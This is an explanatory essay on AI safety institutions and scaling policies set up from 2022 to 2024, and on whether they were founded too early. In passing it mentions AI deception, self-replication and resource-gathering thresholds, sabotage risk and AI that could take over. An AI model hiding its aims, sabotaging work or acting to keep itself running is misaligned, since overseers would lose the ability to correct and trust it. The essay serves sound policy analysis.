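# Safety institutions and norms established before dangerous AI capabilities

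## What was built before AI models became dangerous, and when

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers never intended. Many of the field's institutions date from between 2022 and 2024, when the companies that train the most capable systems, called frontier models, set up safety teams and published rules for their own conduct. The British and American governments founded bodies to test the models, and a few small non-profits began testing them independently. No developer had yet judged that one of its models could help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first treated a model as posing that risk in May 2025, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so two months later.

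The first version of Anthropic's safety policy (2023) roughly defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model, that would not have happened without it. OpenAI used a similar scale a few months later. Nobody could tell in advance which model would first be capable of such harm. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, Anthropic compared the situation to a car industry in which any new car might have a rocket booster. Its approach was to test models often and decide beforehand what to do if a test found a dangerous capability.

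### The basic terms

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, named in advance in a policy, at which a developer treats a model as able to help cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the ability to act on their own. A model could reach High for weapons by giving enough help that anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could create a threat of this kind. At Critical, anyone could do so with the model's help, even without training. In cybersecurity, a model reached High if it could find and develop valuable attacks on well-defended systems with no human involved, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. It reached Critical if it could find and exploit unknown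 flaws in all software projects, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal.

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability. Anthropic's 2023 policy required such safeguards if a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would probably fail to steal them. It also could not release the model if expert testers, known as red-teamers, could still get seriously dangerous help from it. If Anthropic could not meet these conditions in time, it promised to pause training or delay release. OpenAI's rule used risk scores that took safeguards into account. It would release only models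 that scored Medium or below and continue developing only those that scored High or below.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. An ASL is strictly a set of safeguards, but people also use the term for models, as in "an ASL-3 model". Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2 because it sometimes gave weapons-related information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be much use. The safeguards just described belong to ASL-3. A model could also trigger ASL-3 by succeeding 50% of the time on a list of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and keep itself running with nobody trying to stop it. Anthropic (2023) left ASL-4 undefined when it announced the policy, because that level was too far from the systems of the time, but committed to defining it before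 reaching ASL-3.

A *scaling policy* is a company's published policy built on capability thresholds. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The idea came from ARC Evals, a small non-profit testing group that now goes by the name METR. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group listed five things a good policy needs:

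- limits, meaning the test results that would make it unsafe to continue;
- protections, meaning the safeguards that current models require;
- evaluation, meaning procedures that catch warning signs early;
- response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the company keeps its word.

Anthropic's policy appeared a week before this general description of the idea. Eleven more companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

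A *safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models, and the British one is the oldest. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, technology secretary Donelan (2023) said its mission was to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the government wanted it to look for everything from social bias to a complete loss of human control over AI.

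An *outside evaluator* is an organisation, independent of both the developer and the government, that tests models or reviews a developer's safety claims. One example is Apollo Research, in London, which specialises in deception, where a model hides that its aims differ from its developer's. At its founding, Apollo Research (2023) said it intended to act as an external auditor for the leading companies' models.

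*Pre-deployment testing* means testing a finished or nearly finished model shortly before its release. METR has done this for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3, according to a copy of Wikipedia's METR article hosted by PrivacyTools. The term can also cover services built on a model. Apollo Research mentions in its first-year review that it red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers retrain a model on their own data, before OpenAI deployed it.

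### Founding dates and lead times

METR is the oldest of these bodies. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and formed ARC Evals as a division of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit run by Paul Christiano. The division became a separate organisation, called METR, in December 2023. The British government set up a taskforce in April 2023. According to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, it aimed to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Apollo Research announced its launch on 29 May 2023.

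In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured. OpenAI said such systems seemed far off but thought they could arrive within the decade.

Most of the rest came in the autumn. Anthropic's RSP took effect on 19 September 2023. In late October OpenAI announced a second team, Preparedness, which *AI's DEFCON Team* (Das, 2023) reported on the 27th. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI gave the team the job of forecasting and testing for catastrophic risks and writing a policy to govern the response. The Preparedness Framework followed on 18 December. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that its "proactive" approach aims to develop the science of catastrophic risk before it is first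 needed.

Rishi Sunak announced a British AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, and the US Department of Commerce announced an American one on 1 November. A day later, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called the British institute the world's first. The institute made the UK's existing taskforce permanent, and within months it reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing. It has since been renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American institute, originally US AISI, became CAISI and then CAISSI.

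Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own scaling policies. Anthropic (2026), in a retrospective on its policy, writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI's followed after three months and Google DeepMind's after eight.

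Models that developers treated as hazardous came later. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The first model it launched as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026, according to the model's system card (the safety report published with a model). In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical in cybersecurity.

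The table gives the lead time from each founding to each of these dates, in months, counted from calendar month to calendar month.

| Body or rule | Begun | To ASL-3 (May 2025) | To High, biology (July 2025) | To High, cyber (Feb 2026) | To Critical, cyber (Sept 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Evals | 2022 | 29–40 | 31–42 | 38–49 | 45–56 |
| UK taskforce | April 2023 | 25 | 27 | 34 | 41 |
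| Apollo Research | May 2023 | 24 | 26 | 33 | 40 |
| OpenAI Superalignment team | July 2023 | 22 | 24 | 31 | 38 |
| Anthropic RSP | Sept 2023 | 20 | 22 | 29 | 36 |
| OpenAI Preparedness team | Oct 2023 | 19 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| US AISI | Nov 2023 | 18 | 20 | 27 | 34 |
| UK AISI | Nov 2023 | 18 | 20 | 27 | 34 |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Dec 2023 | 17 | 19 | 26 | 33 |
| METR as a separate body | Dec 2023 | 17 | 19 | 26 | 33 |
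| Google DeepMind framework | May 2024 | 12 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 12 | 14 | 21 | 28 |

The most telling comparisons are between the date of a company's policy and the dates when it treated its systems as reaching its own thresholds. Anthropic had 20 months between its first RSP and ASL-3. OpenAI had 19 months between its policy and treating a system as High in biology, 26 before High in cybersecurity and 33 before Critical. Anthropic predicted the timing fairly well in 2023, when it expected the ASL-3 requirements to become a real constraint "in the next year or two".

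These figures show only when work began, and some of it did not last. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, a year before the first of the four dates. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists three revisions of the RSP between September 2023 and the end of May 2025, the last in the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, so the High and Critical levels in force on the later dates are worded differently from those described above.

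### Why "before danger" has no sharp date

At least three of the four threshold dates mark when a developer acted as a precaution, without confirming that its model had crossed the threshold. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it said it was applying its High safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model is clearly close to a threshold but nobody can establish whether it has crossed it. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer confidently argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies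 take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

A precautionary date may come too early. Testers may also miss a capability that is already there, because a model's score depends on how hard they work to draw out its best performance. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the RSP, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

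Developers sometimes act without declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, which was then the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It added that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

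So each of the four dates is best read as when a company began treating a model as if it were dangerous. The danger itself may have begun earlier or later, or may not have existed yet. If the dates were off by a few months, most of the lead times above would still be a year or more. The uncertainty matters most for Google DeepMind's framework and the Seoul commitments, which came only twelve months before ASL-3.

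### The two questions

The bodies and rules of 2022 to 2024 may have made safety work on later, more dangerous models more valuable. Their effect is the difference between the harm that work prevents with them in place and the harm it would prevent without them. They don't deserve credit for all the harm prevented, because researchers would have kept studying dangerous models anyway, and companies would have acted on some of the findings.

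Suppose that in 2026 testers discover that a new model will help a novice with a dangerous step in making a pathogen. A scaling policy may require the developer to hold the model back, and a safety institute may have staff who can check the result. Without the policy and the institute, the testers would still have their finding, and the developer might still fix the fault. If it would have done so just as soon, the institutions added nothing in that case, however good the testing was. Their value therefore depends largely on *uptake*, meaning whether a safety finding changes what a developer or government does. Some work, such as an institute's own tests, would not have existed in the same form without these institutions. The fair comparison for that work is the same people doing similar work elsewhere.

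The other question is whether these bodies were set up too early for anyone to know what design would fit the risk that actually arrived. An institute that tests finished models just before release fits a danger that begins with release, but fits much less well if the danger begins while the developer is still using the model in-house. A bad fit does not by itself prove that the founders moved too soon, because people designing the same body two years later might have made the same mistake. Proving that requires evidence that waiting would have produced a better design, and that the improvement would have been worth the years without an institution.

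## The case that early institutions make later safety work worth more

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple it. His paper contains most of the general argument for building safety institutions early, though he wrote it nine years before the first scaling policy and did not discuss AI companies or safety institutes.

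He starts with a reason to wait. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, a problem he calls *nearsightedness*, so other things being equal an hour of work is worth more if done later. He then lists four effects that favour working earlier: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

### Four reasons to start early

*Course setting* means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and correcting it if not. An earlier correction benefits more of the later work. Ord imagines a movement that is training specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists. An AI company in 2023 had to divide its effort between securing model weights, teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, and studying whether a model's aims match its developer's. To write a scaling policy, the company has to find out which safeguards it lacks.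 If thieves could easily copy the weights, the company is much better off learning this 20 months before the weights become dangerous than in the same month.

*Self-improvement* covers education, better organisation and political influence, but only where the gain lasts and needs little upkeep. A reputation for accuracy fits well. Outsiders can judge a testing group only by its past calls, and the group can best build that record on models that pose little danger, where its early mistakes do little damage. Skilled staff fit fairly well, as long as they stay. An access agreement, under which a developer lets outsiders test its models, saves the two sides from negotiating each time, but only while both keep renewing it. Individual tests fit badly. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the lasting asset is the ability to write new ones. Ord also includes anything that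 makes an organisation less likely to collapse, which he considers particularly important.

*Growth* means spending labour now to get more labour later. Money that earns a few per cent above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting is faster. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could very well produce a hundred hours of later work, though the return drops once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. He also warns that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart. A testing group contributes to this growth when its first testers train new ones, or when they stay in the field but leave the group because a company or government hires them to start a similar team.

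*Serial depth* concerns work that has to happen in order, however many people are available to do it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR make the public case for scaling policies, describes an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). To find out how a future model might coach a novice through making a biological weapon, researchers can have a human expert play the model. One group of novices does harmless laboratory tasks with the expert on chat, and another group works without the expert. The researchers learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. The trial also produces the transcripts they need before they can write a quick automated test. Such a test might give a model a participant's photo of an experiment in progress and check whether it diagnoses the problem as well as an expert would.

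Ord was less certain about serial depth than about the other three effects. He did not know how many years ahead such work needs to begin, or how the benefit compares with the loss from working on the wrong problem.

### How much time the argument needs

Ord placed most of the risk 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. He thought it quite plausible that narrow research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. Both figures are rough judgements with no calculation behind them.

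The bodies set up from 2022 to 2024 had far less time before the first models that developers treated as dangerous. Suppose a field grows by 20% a year, within the double-digit range Ord thought typical of young movements. It would be about 95 times as large after 25 years, but only a little over a third larger after the 20 months that Anthropic had before ASL-3. Growth therefore matters much less for work on the first dangerous models than it does in Ord's paper.

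The argument from serial depth, that some work has to be done in sequence, holds up better. The business examples Ord knew of had chains of a couple of years at most, so serial depth was a weak reason to start in 2014 but a fairly strong one to start in 2023. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will be useful, should also shrink as the danger approaches, because people can study direct ancestors of the models that worry them. How much it had shrunk by 2023 is disputable.

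More serious dangers may still be years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He is very unsure of the date, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. If the median is right, a safety institution founded in 2023 has about fifteen years to prove useful against that danger, provided it lasts.

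Ord still recommends founding organisations and research fields despite this uncertainty. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. But he also told Forethought's readers that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today. That weakens his earlier advice to concentrate on growth and leave most direct work for later.

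Institutions are partly protected from nearsightedness if they consist of resources that people can use against whatever danger arrives. Ord gives money, influence and supporters as examples. Karnofsky makes a similar point about safeguards in his Carnegie Endowment essay. Many different threats call for strong security around model weights, so a company that builds it for one threat will probably also have some protection against threats nobody has thought of.

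### What the advocates expected in 2023

METR, still called ARC Evals, gave three main reasons for scaling policies in its first post about them in September 2023. One was that people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could support the same policy. Those who feared imminent danger could expect the tests to halt development soon, while those who thought it too early to worry could expect development to continue. This is also an argument for acting early, and one that Ord's paper does not contain. A company that thinks catastrophe is decades away gives up little by promising to stop if a test finds a dangerous capability. It may be much less willing to make that promise once stopping would cost it a product. (Of course, it may also be less willing to keep it.)

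METR's second reason, that a company would learn which safeguards to work on first, describes course setting. The third was that companies' early work would serve as practice for regulation. METR wanted governments to eventually require tests for dangerous capabilities, but expected that a huge number of details would need to be worked out, such as which tests to run, how often to run them, and which safeguards each capability calls for. Companies could start working out these details immediately. Outsiders would compare and criticise their policies, the companies would improve them, and regulators would later have working procedures to start from and experienced people to hire. METR did not expect regulators to simply copy the companies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards.

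*ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) preserves the original version of METR's post, which presented responsible scaling policies as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. METR edited the post a month later, after readers worried that it would seem to offer these policies as a good substitute for regulation or a global pause. The edited version says that voluntary commitments are insufficient, that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that would reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

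In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10%, and thought that in that case the world could not have adequate protection in time. Information security alone could take years to build up. He would have wanted a global pause backed by regulation if everyone had shared his views. Because they did not, he supported scaling policies as something that people with very different views could accept. He also thought that the best regulation would be very hard to design, and that the usual way to deal with a hard design problem is to make a first attempt, learn from its shortcomings and try again. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

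*We're not ready* acknowledges that governments might treat scaling policies as enough and not regulate further. It argues that if support for regulation is strong, lawmakers will treat industry rules as a minimum, and if support is weak, industry rules that include a conditional pause are better than having no such rule. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the possibility that the industry rules themselves reduce support for regulation.

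Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind its version of the idea, addressed that possibility in the autumn of 2023. He believed that scaling policies made effective regulation more likely, because they would show lawmakers what companies already did and make serious precautions seem legitimate. He would have had significant reservations about them if he had thought they made regulation harder. He estimated that a very good policy, properly carried out, might cut the risk perhaps tenfold, assuming that clear signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. He thought even preliminary policies helped by creating urgency around safeguards.

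Advocates were less clear about whether a company should pause alone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic titled his 2023 post *RSPs are pauses done right*, and a later comment under it quotes an interview in which Karnofsky says that a promise to pause regardless of other companies "was never the intent". The documents of 2023 also differed on this. METR suggested a clause that would let a company continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy contained a stricter principle, that another company's dangerous model does not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. A reader in 2023 could fairly have taken that as a promise to stop alone if necessary.

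A year later Karnofsky gave a rough timetable for the rest of the plan. Over the next one to two years, more organisations would publish if-then commitments and try them out. Formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might become possible about two years after he wrote. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards eight months after the essay appeared, before even the first stage was due to end. Karnofsky had warned the Carnegie Endowment's readers not to assume that if-then commitments would be good enough to contain the risks if extremely dangerous capabilities came in the next few years, though he said the commitments might help.

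### Anthropic's theory of change

In its 2026 retrospective, Anthropic gives what it calls a rough description of four ways it had hoped the RSP would make a difference.

A public target can act as an internal *forcing function* by making an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) describe how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had this effect. Amodei, the company's chief executive, had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. He said that missing an RSP deadline would directly affect the company's ability to train models and ship products on time. The teams responsible for security, misuse, red-teaming and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance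 of being ready for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The policy thus led the company to budget that year for a danger that might be two years away. This only works if the target is set early enough to leave time for hiring.

Anthropic also hoped for a *race to the top*, in which other companies would adopt similar policies and compete to have better safeguards. When it announced the RSP in 2023, it argued that companies have a commercial reason to solve certain safety problems quickly if they must solve them before training a more powerful model. If all the leading companies follow this rule, the one best at safety can move ahead first, but a company that follows it alone may fall behind.

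The other two mechanisms also involved people outside the industry. First, when a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence from its tests to persuade other companies and governments to act, creating more consensus about the risks. Second, some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be too difficult for one company, and Anthropic hoped that by then the world would see the danger clearly and governments would coordinate the response.

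The first two mechanisms are clear in what Anthropic published in 2023. The others are much clearer in the 2026 account than in the original announcement or Amodei's speech, so they may partly reflect hindsight. Amodei did call scaling policies a prototype for regulation and ask governments to turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes. Anthropic judges that the forcing function and the race to the top largely worked, but that the hopes for consensus and government action were mostly not met.

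In its first policy, Anthropic described its AI Safety Level (ASL) system as partly "building the airplane while flying it", and said that any attempt to define every level in 2023 would almost certainly become outdated. It therefore left ASL-4 undefined, betting that the general framework would last even if most of the details of later levels changed.

### A worked example

A simple model shows why early institutions could help a lot. Suppose a safety finding has value only if testers make it in time, the people who matter believe it, and those people act on it. Its expected value is then proportional to the product of the chances of each step, given that the previous step succeeded. The numbers below are invented.

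Without institutions, let the chances be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3:

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036

With institutions that fit the risk well, let them be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

This is a fivefold gain, although none of the three probabilities more than doubled. Experienced testers with access raise the first, a record of accuracy raises the second, and a scaling policy or a regulator raises the third. If the institutions improve the first two but leave the third, uptake, at 0.3, the gain is only threefold.

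Now suppose that the founders may have guessed wrong about the risk, and that a badly fitting institution halves the value of a finding by sending people to the wrong tests or wasting their time. If *f* is the chance of a good fit, the expected multiplier is

5*f* + 0.5(1 − *f*)

This exceeds 1 once *f* passes about 0.11, so the founders could get the design wrong about eight times out of nine and still break even.

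The founders could have done something else with their time, so the institution should be compared with that alternative rather than with nothing. Suppose the same labour, spent directly on safety research, would have raised the value of later findings by a third. The institution then has to beat a multiplier of 1.33, which requires *f* to exceed about 0.19. On these numbers, someone who thinks the founders of 2023 had even a one in four chance of getting the design roughly right should have told them to go ahead.

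The model leaves out upkeep, which matters more the earlier an institution starts. Suppose that running an institution until the danger arrives takes as much labour as founding it. If the gain from direct research is proportional to labour, spending the total on research instead would now produce a two-thirds increase, and *f* must exceed about 0.26.

It also ignores that the three chances may rise and fall together. Suppose politics is friendly to safety half the time and hostile the other half. With a well-fitting institution, suppose the chances are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 in friendly times and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 in hostile ones. The averages are still 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, but the average product is 0.333. Without an institution, suppose they are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 in friendly times and 0.1 each in hostile ones. The averages are again unchanged, and the average product is 0.088. The gain falls from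 fivefold to about 3.8, though other invented numbers could raise it instead. Institutions may also be most likely to fit well where they are least needed, because designers guess best about dangers that everyone can see coming, and companies might have prepared for those anyway.

False reassurance could damage the argument more than either of these. If an institute tests a model for the wrong danger and finds nothing, the developer may release a model that it would otherwise have held back. The institute has then helped to cause harm, and its multiplier can fall below zero. The table shows how this changes the required chance of a good fit. A multiplier of −1 means harm as large as the benefit that safety findings would have brought without an institution.

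| Multiplier with a good fit | Multiplier with a bad fit | *f* needed to beat having no institution | *f* needed to beat direct research (1.33) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The case for building early holds for a fivefold gain even if failure would be fairly harmful. It is much weaker if the gain is only twofold. Founders who also risked false reassurance on this scale would then have to be right more than three-quarters of the time to do better than direct research.

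## The case that they were built too early to be shaped well

The worked example depends heavily on *f*, the chance that an institution fits the danger that arrives. People who think the institutions came too early believe *f* was low because even careful founders had no hazardous model to study. Anthropic recalled in 2026 that language models in September 2023 were essentially chat interfaces. Its newer models browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions, and each new ability has brought new risks.

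### How early work loses its value

In a paper for the Global Priorities Project, Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest threat to humanity's survival and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. It might then turn out that another threat mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she left herself needlessly exposed to bad luck, since she could have waited until she knew more.

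He estimates that specific research done early may be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it can lose value in four ways. It may address the wrong risk, address the right risk in the wrong way, duplicate what others would have done, or take far more effort than it would with later tools. If each of these independently cut the expected value by only 44%, about a tenth of it would remain (0.56⁴).

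A capability threshold can go wrong in similar ways. Whoever sets one has to guess which ability will be dangerous, whether a test can detect it, which safeguard will work, and whether the company will be able to afford that safeguard when a model reaches the threshold.

They also have to guess what governments will do. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that scaling policies appeared roughly when aggressive regulation looked most likely. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had begun to warn publicly of catastrophe a few months earlier, and the British summit and an American executive order on AI were about to follow. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a very different 2026, so the founders were poorly placed to predict politics as well as AI.

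### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a more general version of the problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now everyone knows about the harms, but too many other things depend on the car for it to be changed easily, a problem Collingridge called *entrenchment*.

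Only half of the dilemma supports waiting. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become clear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into the economy. Founders of safety institutions who wait for that evidence may get it just as the industry becomes hard to steer.

Collingridge's own remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and undo their effects at little expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes some of his more specific advice, which includes keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and choosing an option with low fixed costs when nobody knows what it will cost to reverse a decision. By these standards the founders of 2023 did fairly well. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy without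 going through a legislature, and several small testing groups are probably easier to redirect than one large agency.

Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to change conflicts with the purpose of a scaling policy, though not with the purpose of hiring testers. The if-then commitments in such a policy are useful because they are hard to abandon when they become inconvenient, but this also makes mistaken ones more harmful. One critic, replying to Karnofsky's 2026 post, argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

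Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that people who are truly ignorant of the future cannot tell how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution they did not foresee. When time is short, a less flexible plan may be just as reasonable. But he also thinks complete ignorance is rare. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. He advises trying varied designs while knowledge is scarce, and narrowing the set as predictions start to succeed.

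AI in 2023 was arguably closer to the electric car, since Anthropic had already seen Claude 2 give weapons-related information, if unreliably. Croy's advice about variety is harder to reconcile with what happened, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund warn that the industry should not settle on one approach too soon.

### Karnofsky's diagnosis

Karnofsky is an unusual critic of the early policies because he helped METR develop and promote the idea behind them. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the promise to pause. His criticism is therefore also a defence of his later work, and he has a financial interest in Anthropic, which he disclosed in 2023.

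In Karnofsky's account, the designers started from a threat, asked in the abstract which safeguards would keep the risk low, and based their targets on those safeguards rather than on what a company could achieve. He accepted this partly because he expected companies to push back against impossible demands, and partly because a target that looked impossible might become possible. He doubted that anyone could protect model weights from government hackers if very powerful AI came soon, but still thought it useful for companies to agree on the goal, start work and "figure something out" later. He did not expect people to treat the policies as hard promises by a single company, and their doing so made the policies very difficult to revise.

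He also thinks the designers overestimated how clearly tests would show danger. They imagined a single "risk line" that a model would cross. The line had to come early enough to stop a company before it imposed serious risk on the world, but late enough that the evidence gave a campaign for global action a realistic chance.

In practice, the point at which a company could no longer rule out danger came before the point at which it could demonstrate it. With biological weapons, Anthropic was still in the "zone of ambiguity" between the two nine months after it activated ASL-3. A company that promises to stop as soon as it can no longer rule out danger has to stop while it has little evidence to show anyone else. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate, a company that did so would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

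He concludes that a good target should pass three tests:

- It should be *ambitious*, so that people do more than they otherwise would.
- It should be *achievable*. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he would finish faster by chasing his personal best than by chasing the world record.
- It should be *robustly beneficial*, meaning that the work will still be worth doing if the future turns out differently, even when compared with other uses of the same effort. For example, a model that firmly refuses to help with a few dangerous topics may be less valuable than one that is moderately resistant on many.

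He thinks Anthropic's work to stop users from extracting weapons advice passed the first two tests, but he is unsure about the third. The protection people expected against state hackers at higher safety levels failed the second test.

These tests are much easier to apply to a target one year away than to one five years away, because designers need to know what engineers will be able to do and which threats will matter. The founders of 2023 would have set near targets and said little about distant ones if they had followed the tests strictly. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, as Williams and Freund describe, while the new one covers only the next level because Anthropic considers anything further "overly rigid".

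The second test is also risky because the company itself decides what is achievable and has commercial reasons to aim low. A target based on the danger at least shows how far short the company falls. Anthropic has kept such targets, but now mostly as recommendations for the whole industry.

At least one of the errors may have had little to do with timing. The critic who replied to Karnofsky says he repeatedly told Anthropic's staff that no company could keep out state hackers without drastic measures. He calls himself an amateur in computer security but says specialists had known this for decades. If he is right, the designers could have avoided the mistake in 2023 by asking specialists.

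He also believes the target did harm. When he argued that China would steal the weights of any powerful American model, people answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. The evidence is weak because it rests on his memory of conversations, but the exchange is a plausible example of a badly chosen rule giving false reassurance.

### Capacity and rules

Ord's point that nearsightedness matters less for general-purpose resources also applies within a safety institution. If the main danger turns out to be cyberattacks rather than pathogens, the institution can still use its skilled staff, its access to models and its reputation for being right, though it may have to retrain some testers and hire others. Its threshold for pathogens would not help against cyberattacks, so it would have to write a new one. In 2023 it may therefore have been too early to set thresholds and the safeguards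 attached to them, but not to build up staff, access and reputation.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gave governments similar advice. He warned that laws are hard to revise because every change means another political battle, and that even giving an agency the power to write rules is hard to undo. He suggested creating institutes that could hire qualified people but had limited powers, such as publishing non-binding advice. Governments could strengthen or weaken them later, depending partly on how much credibility they earned. He also suggested requiring companies to publish risk practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, and leaving the details to the companies.

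According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. This makes the early design harder to reverse, but the laws mainly require developers to have a framework. A company can still replace a mistaken threshold in its own policy fairly easily.

But in practice, capacity and rules are hard to separate. An institution's first task influences whom it hires and what they learn to do. A group that starts with biological weapons will recruit biologists, and a group that sees models only in the last weeks before release will develop tests that fit into those weeks. An institution can change later, but that takes time and money, and its leaders may not want to.

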